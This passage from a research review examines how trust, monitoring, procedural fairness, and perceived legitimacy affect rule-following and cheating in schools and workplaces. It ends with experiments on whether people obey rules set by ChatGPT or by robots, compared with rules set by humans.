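The researchers repeated the full-trust version twice, with 2,230 Americans and then with 3,137 people in the United Kingdom. The averages were 4.13 and 3.76, both clearly above the 3.5 expected from honest reports. If all the liars claimed sixes, about 25% of the American group and 10% of the UK group lied, so people who received full trust were not reliably honest. Neither repetition included the group whose partners had passed on only £1, so the evidence for a gap between the groups comes from one study.

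The Ontario Institute for Studies in Education (OISE, 2024) describes experiments with 328 kindergarten children that tested a kind of trust closer to what a teacher might offer. An adult asked some of the children to help with a small task, such as holding her house keys, and told them that she would trust them in future. On a counting test she gave afterward, these children cheated significantly less than children who had not received her trust. The research team recommends trust in place of threats or punishment, but the experiments compared trust only with its absence, so they don't show whether it works better than a proctor.

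Studies comparing proctored and unproctored university exams conflict. In *Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating*, a field study of 296 students, one class took a proctored exam and three took different versions of an unproctored exam. In one unproctored version, students heard just beforehand that they were trusted to act with integrity. Cheating was significantly more common in the unproctored exams, although with so few classes the result could reflect differences between the classes. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of Unproctored vs. Teacher-Proctored Exams in Reducing Students' Cheating*, randomly assigned students to exams and found the reverse, with cheating as low as 7.9% without a proctor against 22.7% with one, according to King (2024) in *OISE co-led research challenges long-held assumptions about exam supervision and academic integrity*.

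### Monitoring at work

Employers have watched staff electronically for decades, by counting keystrokes, recording calls or tracking location. Kalischko and Riedl's review of research going back to the 1980s, *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (2021), lists higher productivity, better planning and safer workplaces as possible benefits, and more stress and lower job satisfaction as possible harms. This evidence is mainly about willingness. An employee can strongly dislike monitoring and still follow every rule, especially if the job is hard to replace.

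A field experiment with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company, who phoned people to ask for donations, dealt more directly with dishonesty. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* uses it to explain an employer's dilemma. Monitoring may weed out employees who break the rules, but it may also damage the morale and motivation of the others. A manager who doesn't know how many of each kind the company employs cannot predict the overall effect.

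The purpose employees see behind monitoring also seems to matter. According to *Performance Monitoring, Subordinate's Felt Trust and Ambidextrous Behavior*, they regard it as fairer when they think it is meant to help them develop than when they take it as a warning about their future conduct. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) similarly expect people to accept tracking more readily when they experience it as feedback. Workers may judge a system fair and still behave dishonestly under it, but those who see monitoring as help have less reason to feel distrusted.

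### When control backfires

Control can crowd out people's own reasons for acting well only if they have such reasons. In Romania and Indonesia, teachers had been supplying answers in exams, so there was little honesty to lose, and stricter arrangements reduced the fraud. The same measures are riskier in a class where most students would have been honest anyway. Many of Serrano's students at Brown seem to have cheated despite signing a pledge, which suggests that teachers may overestimate how honest their students are.

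The kind of control matters as well as the amount. Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990) videotaped lessons and had coders rate how far the teachers relied on controlling methods, such as giving directives and offering no choice. Students did worse on later tasks only if their teachers were under pressure and used these methods. Since all the rated lessons were recorded, recording alone can't explain why some students did worse than others.

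Rules don't necessarily have this effect. Mutter, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *More Direction but Less Freedom?*, ran three online experiments in which 1,176 students and other adults did an open-ended writing task. Task rules gave people a clearer sense of direction, which may have made the writing slightly more enjoyable. A school can therefore keep a clear rule about AI in essays without necessarily reducing students' interest, and decide separately whether to scan the essays.

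Strong enough control can work even on people who resent it. In the worked example, a 50% chance of being caught more than made up for the lost M, and a high enough minimum would do the same in the principal-agent game. Schools rarely have that much control outside the exam hall. A college that announced it was scanning essays but caught as few offenders as Harvard seems to would be close to the light monitoring in the table. It would show its students that it distrusted them without giving the dishonest ones much to fear.

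## Do students comply more with human authority they see as legitimate?

A school that catches few offenders depends on students who follow its rules willingly. In the best-known account of that willingness, Tom Tyler (2015) argues that belief in the legitimacy of the police and courts affects whether people obey the law at least as much as worry about punishment does, and that this belief comes mainly from fair treatment. In *Why Children Follow Rules*, Tyler and Trinkner apply the idea to families, schools and juvenile justice, and argue for authority based on consent rather than coercion. Their book reviews other people's research, so the argument is only as strong as those studies.

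### From fair treatment to good behavior

Suppose a teacher hears a student out before deciding on a punishment. According to Tyler, the student comes to see the teacher as entitled to make such decisions, and then follows the teacher's rules even when nobody is watching. Fair treatment would raise M in the earlier worked example. Walters and Bolger trace this sequence to Tyler's 1990 work and point out that fair treatment might also affect compliance directly. For example, a student might behave well for a kind teacher out of gratitude, with no opinion about the teacher's right to give orders.

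Both routes fit in one line:

effect of fairness on compliance = a × b + c

Here a is how much legitimacy rises when perceived fairness rises by one point, b is how much compliance rises when legitimacy rises by one point, and c is the direct effect of perceived fairness on compliance. With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.4 for b and zero for c, a one-point gain in perceived fairness raises compliance by 0.2 points. A training course for teachers that lifts students' fairness ratings by only 0.3 points would then raise compliance by 0.06 points. A trial of the course might not detect an effect that small, even if Tyler is right about every step.

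Researchers usually measure fairness and legitimacy by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. The fairness statements cover how respectfully officials treat people and whether they base their decisions on the facts and explain them, according to *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured teachers' legitimacy with a ten-item scale in *Childhood trauma and non-suicidal self-injury among Chinese students*. One item is about whether students should follow a teacher's rules even if they dislike how the teacher treats them.

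Conduct is harder to measure. Some researchers ask people which rules they have broken, and others use school records of punishments. Those records depend both on what a student did and on whether an adult decided to report it.

### Trust and discipline in schools

Surveys of adolescents and young adults have found that those who thought the police, their parents or their teachers were fair tended to see that authority as legitimate, and they reported breaking fewer rules in the previous six months. Tyler would expect this pattern, and it held for all three kinds of authority.

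Gregory and Ripski studied classroom defiance through interviews and surveys with 32 high school teachers and 32 students who had been referred for discipline. Students were more cooperative with teachers who tried to prevent trouble by building relationships, and students' trust in the teacher as an authority figure mediated this link. With 32 students, only a correlation of about 0.35 or more is statistically significant, so a study this small tends to miss weak relationships and exaggerate those it detects.

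Larger surveys have similar results. *Trust, behavior, and high school outcomes* found that, in a nationally representative sample of 10,585 American public high school students, those who trusted had fewer behavioral incidents, regardless of family circumstances, school size or earlier grades. In a statewide sample of more than 7,300 ninth-graders in 290 high schools, *Authoritative School Discipline*, by Gregory, Cornell and colleagues, linked lower bullying to consistent enforcement of the rules and adults who care about students. The role of enforcement fits Tyler's account as much as it fits deterrence, because a rule that teachers apply only to some students isn't fair.

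The most detailed school study is *Loss of Institutional Trust Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Adolescents* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2017). It surveyed 277 students, about half African American and half White, at a middle school in the northeastern United States twice a year from sixth to eighth grade. Six questions measured trust, including whether teachers and other adults treated the student, and students of the same race, fairly.

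Trust fell among both African American and White students, but faster among African American students, and a clear gap opened in seventh grade. Students lost trust during the school year but not over the summer, so growing older cannot fully explain the decline. School records suggest that discipline also played a part. In sixth grade, 55% of African American students had at least one disciplinary incident, compared with 24% of White students. In the one cohort for which the school recorded reasons, 25% of African American students and 8% of White students had been in trouble for defiance or disobedience, which are matters of teachers' judgment. For more clear-cut offenses such as cheating and fighting, the figures were 7% and 4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Even African American students with a clean record lost trust, perhaps because they saw what happened to others.

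African American students with less trust in the spring had more disciplinary incidents the following year. Using Poisson regression, a method for modeling counts, Yeager and colleagues estimated coefficients for trust of −0.26 from sixth to seventh grade and −0.22 from seventh to eighth. If trust entered the model in its original units, a student one point higher on the six-point scale would have about 23% fewer incidents in seventh grade (e^−0.26 ≈ 0.77) and 20% fewer in eighth (e^−0.22 ≈ 0.80). These differences are sizable, but students already in trouble may both distrust the school and keep getting into trouble.

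### Experiments on how teachers treat students

Yeager and colleagues also ran a small experiment at the same school with 88 seventh-graders who had B or C grades. The students wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their teachers marked it with thorough criticism. The researchers attached one of two handwritten notes from the teacher to each essay. One note explained the criticism by saying the teacher had very high expectations and knew the student could reach them. The other said only that the comments were feedback. The teachers did not know who received which note.

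African American students who received the encouraging note had about two-thirds of a standard deviation fewer disciplinary incidents in eighth grade. The note made no difference for White students. In the comparison group, African American students had four times as many disciplinary citations as White students, and the note halved the gap. Most of the adults who disciplined the students in eighth grade were new to them, so the students themselves had probably changed.

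That is a large effect for one sentence, and it rests on 22 African American students in each group at a single school. Yeager and colleagues acknowledge that small samples can produce false positives and inflated effects, and that their results held in many but not all of their alternative analyses. The note also expressed confidence in the student and left the school's rules unchanged, so it tested trust in a teacher more than belief in the school's right to make rules.

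In *Brief intervention to encourage empathic discipline cuts suspension rates in half*, Okonofua, Paunesku and Walton (2016) tried to change how teachers think about misbehavior. They first asked 302 college students to imagine being in middle school and disrupting class by repeatedly getting up to throw things away. In one version, the teacher assigned detention and brought in the principal. In the other, she asked why the student kept moving around and moved the wastebasket closer to the student's desk. On a seven-point scale, the students expected to respect the second teacher far more (5.2 against 2.5) and to be somewhat more motivated to behave (4.4 against 3.8).

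The researchers split the 0.59-point gain in motivation into 1.19 points that came through respect and a remainder of −0.60. Apart from the effect of respect, then, the students expected the understanding teacher to motivate them less than the one who gave detention, as we would expect if detention works as a deterrent. The gain in respect outweighed this difference. But the students were imagining their reactions and had nothing at stake.

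The field trial involved 31 math teachers at five California middle schools. About half completed two online empathy sessions, lasting 45 and 25 minutes, on why students misbehave and how to keep a good relationship with them while disciplining them. They read students' stories and wrote about how they show respect in their own classes. The sessions did not tell teachers to stop punishing. The other teachers completed similar sessions about classroom technology. Over the year, schools suspended 4.6% of students whose teachers had done the empathy sessions and 9.8% of the other teachers' students.

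Okonofua and colleagues also asked students whether adults at school treated them with respect. The sessions did not raise ratings overall, but among previously suspended students ratings rose from 3.85 to 4.70 on a six-point scale, about the same as their classmates' ratings.

Okonofua, Goyer and colleagues (2022) then tested the sessions on a larger scale in *A scalable empathic-mindset intervention reduces group disparities in school suspensions*, recruiting math teachers at 20 middle schools in one large district in the southeastern United States. The What Works Clearinghouse (2024), which reviews education research for the US government, reports that the difference in suspension rates for the whole randomized sample was not statistically significant.

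| | 2016 trial | 2022 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 31 | 66 |
| Students | 1,682 | 5,822 |
| All students suspended, technology sessions | 9.8% | 19.2% |
| All students suspended, empathy sessions | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Black and Hispanic students suspended, technology sessions | 12.3% | 26.5% |
| Black and Hispanic students suspended, empathy sessions | 6.3% | 20.8% |

The overall effect was not clearly replicated. Suspensions fell by about an eighth instead of a half, and the plausible range runs from a rise of 0.7 percentage points to a fall of 5.5. Among Black and Hispanic students, the fall in percentage points was close to the earlier one and unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had predicted before the analysis that these students would benefit most, although they decided how to group students in amendments to the registered plan. Among all other students, the suspension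 rate hardly changed (15.9% against 14.9%). *Through MTSS, Empathic Discipline Program Can Mitigate Racial Disparities in Suspension Rates* (Okonofua and Semko, 2023), a policy brief on the same trial, calls the overall fall meaningful, a stronger claim than the randomized comparison supports.

It is also unclear how much the students' behavior changed. In-school suspensions fell from 14.2% to 9.4%, while out-of-school suspensions stayed at about 9% to 10%. Schools tend to use in-school suspension for minor offenses that are open to interpretation, so some teachers may just have become more lenient. However, students of the trained teachers still had fewer suspensions a year later (16.7% against 20.9%), when nearly all had a different math teacher. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and it covers fewer than half of the students. The trained teachers' new students were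 suspended about as often as other teachers' students (20.2% against 19.7%), so the sessions do not seem to have had a lasting effect on the teachers.

The 2022 trial did not measure students' beliefs about their teachers, so it cannot show that legitimacy, or even respect, explains the result. *Student Perceptions of Discipline and Punishment*, a dissertation, provides more direct evidence by comparing restorative discipline, which asks students to repair the harm they caused, with zero tolerance. Students said they were more willing to change their behavior under the restorative approach, and perceived procedural justice helped explain the difference, but that willingness may not last. In a recent systematic review, Valdebenito describes the evidence on programs to reduce suspension and exclusion as inconclusive.

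### Do well-behaved people simply think well of authority?

Apart from the trials, nearly all the school evidence is correlational, and criminologists have disputed what such evidence shows about the police. In 2017 Nagin and Telep challenged the common view that fair treatment by the police had been shown to make people obey the law. They reached a similar conclusion about crime in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), a review of newer research.

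Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, explains the objection. People who already see the police as legitimate may judge officers' actions more kindly, and people who obey the law may find the police both fair and legitimate. Similarly, a teacher might give two students the same telling-off. One is rarely in trouble and accepts it as fair, while the other is in trouble every week and sees it as another injustice. A survey of such students would find that perceived fairness, legitimacy and good behavior go together, even though the teacher treated both students alike.

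Studies that follow people over time can help show whether legitimacy beliefs change behavior, because the beliefs should come before the change. Walters and Bolger's meta-analysis, *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 196 effect sizes from 64 studies. Perceived fairness predicted legitimacy, legitimacy predicted compliance, and fairness also had a weak direct link to compliance. In the studies that followed people over time, the direct link was no longer significant, but the links from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance were. This favors Tyler's account, but the links could still come from a lasting trait, such as conscientiousness, that makes some people both respect authority and follow rules.

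A newer study, *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025), is less favorable. It surveyed 617 people, mostly from crime hot spots in Baltimore, in three rounds. It found little sign that people who saw the police as fair later felt more obliged to obey them. It found some sign of the reverse, but only between the second and third rounds.

The school data are mixed on the same point. In a second sample of 206 students at a rural Colorado school, Yeager and colleagues found that Latino students who saw bias in school discipline in the fall trusted the school less in the spring, while low trust in the fall did not predict seeing more bias later. In the original school, perceived bias and low trust each predicted the other at some point. Distrust may well reinforce itself, as Yeager and colleagues argue. If so, both sides of the dispute are partly right about the direction.

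Randomized trials avoid the problem because the researchers decide who receives fairer treatment. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, randomly assigned 28 officers to receive intensive training in procedural justice or not, and randomly divided 120 crime hot spots in three American cities between the two groups. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to the other hot spots.

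Weisburd and colleagues report that residents of those areas were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. The trial is good evidence that fair policing doesn't reduce safety and may improve it. It is weak evidence for Tyler's explanation, since conduct changed without a measurable change in belief in police legitimacy. The survey may have missed a change among the people who dealt with the officers, who may be a small share of residents. An earlier meta-analysis that Walters and Bolger discuss also found that police programs improved compliance and cooperation without raising legitimacy.

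In a doctoral thesis, Posch defends the theory with a randomized trial in Scotland and several online experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom. Posch uses causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate belief, and concludes that procedural justice is central. This is a better test than a survey, but randomly varying how officers treat people does not randomly vary what those people believe. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that nothing else shapes both their beliefs and their conduct.

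Institutions may not raise compliance much by trying to be fairer. *The limits of procedural justice* accepts that perceived fairness and legitimacy go together, but finds little evidence that trying to make policing fairer will substantially increase cooperation. Nagin and Telep now recommend valuing fair treatment for its own sake and expecting only modest gains in compliance. The two empathy trials can reasonably be read the same way.

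### Students who cannot leave

Tyler's theory could apply to schools even though students rarely choose them, since citizens don't choose their police force either. But most people seldom deal with an officer, while a student sees the same teachers nearly every day, and the person who enforces the rules often also gives the grades. Fair or unfair treatment therefore has many more chances to add up, which may be why one encouraging note or a short course for teachers could matter.

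The same dependence makes it harder to tell acceptance from resignation. Lin and colleagues asked students whether they agreed with a statement about following the rules of a teacher whose treatment they dislike. Students who agreed may respect the teacher's position, or may have concluded that arguing is pointless. Believing in a teacher's authority may also have drawbacks. Among the 576 Chinese students surveyed, the link between childhood trauma and depression was stronger for those who saw teachers as more legitimate, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The survey was done only once, so it cannot show why.

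Beliefs about teachers may also matter less than beliefs about other authorities. *Harmonizing Legal Socialization to Reduce Antisocial Behavior* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2021) drew on a randomized trial in Brisbane in which police and schools jointly took a cooperative approach to truants. Taking part affected the young people's self-reported antisocial behavior through their views of the police, but not through their views of the school. This might not hold for ordinary classroom rules, because truants have already turned away from school to some extent and the outcome was antisocial behavior in general.

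Recent work has not settled the question. *Fear of Crime Among Adolescents Experiencing Hate-Related Victimization in Schools* (2026) still describes procedural justice in schools as understudied. *School Fairness as a Bullying Victimization Protective Factor* (2026) examines whether students' ratings of fairness reflect the school or their own personalities, Nagin and Telep's objection in a new setting. Interviews in *School alienation and students’ perceptions of teacher justice* (2026) show that students perceive injustice in grading as well as in discipline, so a school that is careful about punishment could still lose their trust over grades.

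Administrators may also have a different idea of fairness from Tyler's. Researchers who recently interviewed 50 school leaders in one American state found that the leaders paid close attention to relationships but relied on cameras and protocols for fair procedure. A recording can help establish who started a fight, and a protocol can keep a principal from favoring one student over another, but neither gives the student a chance to explain.

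## Do people obey rules set by an AI that does not watch them?

Students who trust a teacher have usually dealt with her for months. People have no such history with a chatbot, and if nobody checks whether they follow its rules, they have no punishment to fear either. Suri and colleagues tested this case by giving people a pointless and costly rule, telling some that ChatGPT had chosen it and others that a person had, and counting how many followed it.

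### The coins experiment

In December 2025, 977 American adults took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each saw 20 coins on a screen, and one coin disappeared every second. Participants could press a stop button at any time and keep the remaining coins, worth 10 cents each. A minus sign would at some point change to a plus, and the rule was to press the button only after it did. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so following the rule cost at least $1.20 out of a possible $2.

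Nobody penalized participants for pressing early. Money was the only thing they could gain by it, because they still had to sit out the remaining seconds. Beforehand, they had to work out what they would earn by pressing at two different moments, which made the cost of waiting clear.

Suri and colleagues told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and 490 that another American Prolific user had. ChatGPT had only approved the rule, which people had written and the researchers had used in earlier studies. The researchers gave the task's instructions to a free version of ChatGPT in 100 separate chats and asked whether it would implement the rule, and it answered yes 45 times. Of 291 Prolific users who faced the same choice, 28.2% said yes. No participant communicated with ChatGPT during the task.

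In each group, 313 people followed the rule (64.3% of the ChatGPT group and 63.9% of the other). The researchers had predicted that more people would follow the rule when a person had chosen it.

Such a small difference could mean that the source of the rule didn't matter, or that the study was too small to show that it did. The uncertainty in a difference between two percentages depends on the size of the groups:

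standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p is the share of each group that followed the rule and n is the number of people in it. The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. Equivalence tests normally use a range of 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the plausible range runs from about 4.7 points in the person's favor to 5.4 points in ChatGPT's. Suri and colleagues treated any gap below 6.7 points as negligible, based on their earlier estimate of how far an experimenter's wishes can shift compliance. By that standard the two groups were equivalent. A real gap of 4 points is still possible, and in a school of 1,000 it would mean 40 more students breaking a rule.

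### Who followed the rule

Waiting cost people money and helped nobody, so in the CRISP framework of Gächter and colleagues, only respect for rules and social expectations could explain why they waited. Suri and colleagues therefore asked participants after the task what people should do in such a situation, how many others had followed the rule, and how others would judge someone who broke it.

The answers hardly differed between the groups, but they predicted who had waited. On a four-step scale from "never follow rule" to "always follow rule", each step up went with a 12-point higher chance of having followed the rule. People were also more likely to comply if they expected more of the others to, and less likely if they thought breaking the rule was acceptable. A statistical model that included these beliefs accounted for about 22% of the variation in who followed the rule. Without them,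 the model still included trust, age, sex, politics and region, but accounted for none of the variation.

People gave these answers after they pressed the button. Someone who had just taken the money had a reason to say that many others would do the same, so some of the link may come from behavior influencing belief.

As in the traffic-light study, the researchers also asked participants whether they would follow the rule at different levels of compliance by others, and at different levels of disapproval. Participants' answers could affect their bonuses, so they had a reason to answer truthfully.

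| | Rule from ChatGPT | Rule from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule in the task | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| Would follow it if 0–20% disapproved of breaking it | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| Would follow it if 81–100% disapproved | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| Would follow it if 0–20% of others complied | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Would follow it if 81–100% of others complied | 65.9% | 69.6% |

Other people's opinions and conduct made a large difference in both groups. About a third of participants would follow the rule regardless of how many others disapproved of breaking it, and about one in six would never follow it. The results in the last four rows of the table all slightly favor the person, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

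Attitudes to AI, measured with a 12-item questionnaire, did not predict who followed ChatGPT's rule. The evidence on trust in the rule-setter is less clear. Average trust was slightly below the midpoint of the scale in both groups, and trust alone was not linked to compliance in the task. In the model that included beliefs, people with more trust were slightly less likely to have followed the rule, but in the questions about other people's conduct and disapproval, they were slightly more likely to say they would follow it. Suri and colleagues conclude that trust does not explain compliance here, which is reasonable because the two results conflict.

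### Feeling close to a chatbot

Participants also rated how close they felt to ChatGPT and to a fellow Prolific user by adjusting the overlap between two circles, one for themselves and one for the other. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated the Prolific user 5.7 on average and ChatGPT 3.9. Many felt no closeness to ChatGPT.

This feeling of closeness did not clearly affect whether people followed the rule in the task. In the ChatGPT group, 66.8% of those who felt closer to it followed the rule, compared with 61.7% of those who felt more distant, and the difference could easily be chance. But closeness predicted people's answers about what they would do if others disapproved or complied. Each extra point on the closeness scale went with a rise of about 2 percentage points in compliance.

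ChatGPT's average closeness score in its group was 1.75 points below the person's in the other group. Since each point corresponds to 2 percentage points of compliance, we would expect compliance on these questions to be about 3.5 percentage points lower for ChatGPT. Suri and colleagues found a gap of about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant and disappeared when they took closeness into account. People may therefore obey a machine slightly less because they feel less close to it, but any such effect was too small for this experiment to detect in the task itself.

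In the ChatGPT group, people who felt closer to the rule-setter were more willing to comply at every level of disapproval. The gap was about 14 points when hardly anyone disapproved of breaking the rule and about 15 points when nearly everyone did. The researchers suggest that people who feel closer respond more strongly to what others think, but their figures fit this less well than a simple difference in overall willingness, because disapproval had a similar effect on people who felt closer and people who felt less close. Closeness was not randomly assigned, so people who like following rules may also tend to feel close to others, including chatbots.

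### Obedience without a respected authority

Most people in the ChatGPT group gave up money to follow a rule that nobody enforced. Its members tended to disagree that the rule felt as if it came from a real person, felt distant from ChatGPT and did not especially trust it. The group complied as often as people who thought a person had chosen the rule. Obedience here seems to have needed neither surveillance nor a belief that the AI had any special standing. Felt obligation and social expectation, the M of the earlier worked example, accounted for all of it. Both seem to have come from the existence of a rule and from what people thought others would do about it.

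This reading depends partly on whether participants thought ChatGPT was entitled to give them a rule, which Suri and colleagues did not measure. They asked about trust, including whether people would rely on AI for difficult decisions, but people can doubt an authority's judgment and still accept its right to set rules. Some participants may have thought that anyone the study put in charge of the rule was entitled to set it.

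As in the traffic-light experiments, some participants may have been deferring to the researchers, who wrote the instructions and paid them regardless of who had "chosen" the rule. In *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026), compliance stayed between 52.3% and 57.8% across repeated rounds and rule-setters of different political parties. People may care about rules and not about who makes them, or participants in both studies may have been deferring to the experimenters rather than to the named rule-setter.

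The same problem affects many studies of robots. Chang, Rea and colleagues report in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that researchers who wanted a robot to have authority typically introduced it as an experimenter or a coach, so its authority came from that role. Without such an introduction, the robot may have little authority. Chang and colleagues mention a robot that people ignored when it asked them to keep a safe social distance.

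Schools, however, introduce their software in much the same way. A student who follows an instruction from a monitoring program knows that the school bought the program and that teachers can enforce the instruction. In the coins experiment, as in a school, an institution backs the machine, so the experiment can't show that people would obey the machine on its own.

The rule was also harmless and the stakes were low. Only one of four parts of the study, drawn at random, determined each participant's bonus, so if each part was equally likely, waiting cost about 30 cents on average, not $1.20. Participants made the choice once, so they had no time to grow tired of the rule or to see others getting away with breaking it. Suri and colleagues expect that the source of a rule could matter more when the rule raises moral questions, when compliance benefits or harms the rule-setter, or when people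 deal with an AI repeatedly and can contest its decisions. These conditions are all common in schools.

### When a machine is the boss

Robots that try to direct people face to face have had less success than the coins experiment suggests. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a robot suggest answers in difficult attention and memory tasks and measured how far people moved their answers toward the robot's. The robot presented itself sometimes as a peer and sometimes as an authority, and it could offer money for good answers or take money away for bad ones.

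The peer robot was more persuasive than the authority robot, although studies of people had led the researchers to expect the opposite. The robot was also more persuasive when it controlled rewards than when it controlled penalties. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have seen the robot as a legitimate authority, or may have found it domineering or felt that it threatened their freedom to choose. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson turned to the idea of legitimacy after the surprising result, so the experiment did not test that explanation.

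*Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how justifying a robot's power affects compliance, in three experiments with 431 people. According to a review on the website CHI 2026 map, participants worked online with a virtual robot teammate on uncertain allocation decisions. Whoever led the team made the final decision and controlled the bonuses. The first two experiments varied whether the robot or the human led, and whether the researchers gave a good justification for the leader's power, a bad one or none. The justifications concerned competence and the fairness of the procedure. People complied more with a robot whose power the researchers had justified than with one whose power seemed unjustified.

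The third experiment compared a robot leader with a human one, without such cues. People saw the robot as less legitimate and followed it less, and the difference in perceived legitimacy accounted for the difference in compliance. This is the result that conflicts most with the coins experiment, where the human had no advantage.

The tasks may explain some of the conflict. When a decision is uncertain, it is sensible to follow a robot that has shown competence, because it is probably correct, whether or not anyone thinks it has a right to lead. The justification based on competence therefore mixes up good advice and rightful command. In the coins experiment, the most profitable moment to press the button was obvious, so nobody could think that ChatGPT knew better. The third experiment also shares a weakness with Posch's trials of procedural justice, because the researchers randomly assigned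 the leader but not people's belief in its legitimacy. People who disliked a robot's suggestions may have rated it less legitimate for that reason.

The effect of procedural fairness is harder to attribute to a leader's perceived accuracy, because a fair procedure does not make a leader's estimate more accurate. But the manipulation of legitimacy was relatively weak, and the robot was virtual. For schools that want students to accept an AI supervisor, this is a first piece of evidence that giving good reasons for its role helps, but it does not show how much.

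*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier work on robot authority and describes the results as mixed. In one study, people in a team with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority. In another, by Jois and Wagner, people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered, and they may not have accepted that it had the authority to punish. Of an AI supervisor's tasks, punishment is the least like the coins experiment, in which ChatGPT made a request but could do nothing to anyone who refused.

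In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, 942 people were shown online videos of a robot making requests. In one version, the robot hinted at unusual abilities or a hidden human operator by holding open-ended conversations, replying after irregular delays, moving at uneven speeds and noticing people without looking at them. People who saw this version complied with more of its requests but rated its authority lower. They may have complied because they suspected that someone was behind the robot, which would make this partly an effect of being watched.

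### Robots that won't let people stop

Following a rule once for a few seconds is easier than continuing a dull job after deciding to quit. Researchers at the University of Manitoba asked people to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew from ten to thousands, while an experimenter urged them on whenever they hesitated. According to UM Today, the university's news site, 46% of participants continued for 80 minutes when the experimenter was a small, childlike robot, even after saying they wanted to quit. Some argued with the robot before giving in. With a human experimenter, 86% continued.

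Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland used a similar task and found a smaller gap: 63% of participants under a humanoid robot obeyed, compared with 75% under a person. Participants changed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the person. The university also reports an average time per file of 82 seconds under the robot and 23 under the person. The robot averages do not fit together well, because 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few people who nearly stopped working probably raised the average time, so the number of files is a better measure of how much less people did under the robot.

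The gap in effort was larger than the gap in obedience. In relative terms, about 16% fewer people obeyed the robot, but participants got through about 37% fewer files. A school that checked only whether students had completed an AI tutor's assignments could miss a similar loss of effort.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reports two more studies, in which participants searched for military vehicles in blurry radar images, a difficult task, instead of renaming files. When participants asked to stop, a coach urged them to keep practicing. People went along with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, and with a human coach for longer. How humanlike the robot was, and whether it was in the room or on a screen, made little difference. The first study recruited civilians on a university campus, with an average age of 21, and the second found the same result in people used to a strict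 chain of command.

People seem to obey a robot's orders to hurt someone as readily as a person's. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) adapted Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone in another room what they believed were electric shocks. The modern version stops at ten buttons and 150 volts, according to Science in Poland, and nobody receives a shock. A professor gave the orders to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20, and about 90% of each group obeyed to the end.

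Groups of 20 are too small to show that the robot and the professor were equally effective. Even if 18 people had obeyed the professor and only 12 the robot, the difference would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study is better evidence that people will obey a robot when they should refuse. The same worry applies to less dramatic mistakes. *What If It Is Wrong*, a study of robot supervisors by Karli, Cao and Huang, gives the example of a cook who doubts the robot's instruction, checks the recipe and then uses the wrong ingredient anyway.

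The results suggest that people follow a simple rule about as readily when a machine sets it as when a person does, but are less willing to stay at a task they want to leave when a machine, rather than a person, tells them to. A human experimenter's disappointment may be harder to face than a robot's, and people often stay to avoid an awkward scene. Breaking a rule shown on a screen involves no such scene, whether a person or a machine chose the rule.

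### Honesty toward machines

Participants could break the coins rule without lying, since they pressed the button openly and the program recorded when they did. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has to deceive someone, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether students will be honest with an AI supervisor.

Related experiments give mixed answers. In economic games run by Suri and colleagues, ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of participants. Fairness, trustworthiness and cooperation were all lower than in games between people, whether participants chose to delegate to ChatGPT or it was in charge from the start. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested groups of four in which one member was always a bot. They told some groups that this member was an AI and let others believe it was human. They conclude that people's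 cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether the bot was labelled as an AI or a human.

A physical robot can encourage honesty to some extent. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which a robot with an expressive head, introduced as an instructor, promoted honest behavior in people in the same room. In another study they describe, a patrolling robot discouraged people from taking food, but less than a person sitting quietly did. About one participant in ten took food despite knowing that the robot was watching. These results are closer to deterrence than to the coins experiment, and they do not show whether people feel less guilty about deceiving a machine.

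### From adults to students

The average participant in the coins experiment was 42, but younger people also follow pointless rules, according to a study of adolescents that Suri and colleagues cite. In two rounds a month apart, 60.8% and 62.2% of the adolescents put balls in the bucket that a rule specified, though another bucket paid more. An experimenter set that rule, so the study does not show whether adolescents would follow such a rule if an AI set it.

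None of the experiments on machine authority described here tested schoolchildren, who might obey an AI more or less readily than the people tested. Children are used to following rules they had no part in making, and might treat an AI's rule like any other. But they may also have less respect for the machine. Chang and colleagues mention reports of children abusing a robot while it was making requests of them.

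## Do people respond differently when the watcher or judge is a machine?

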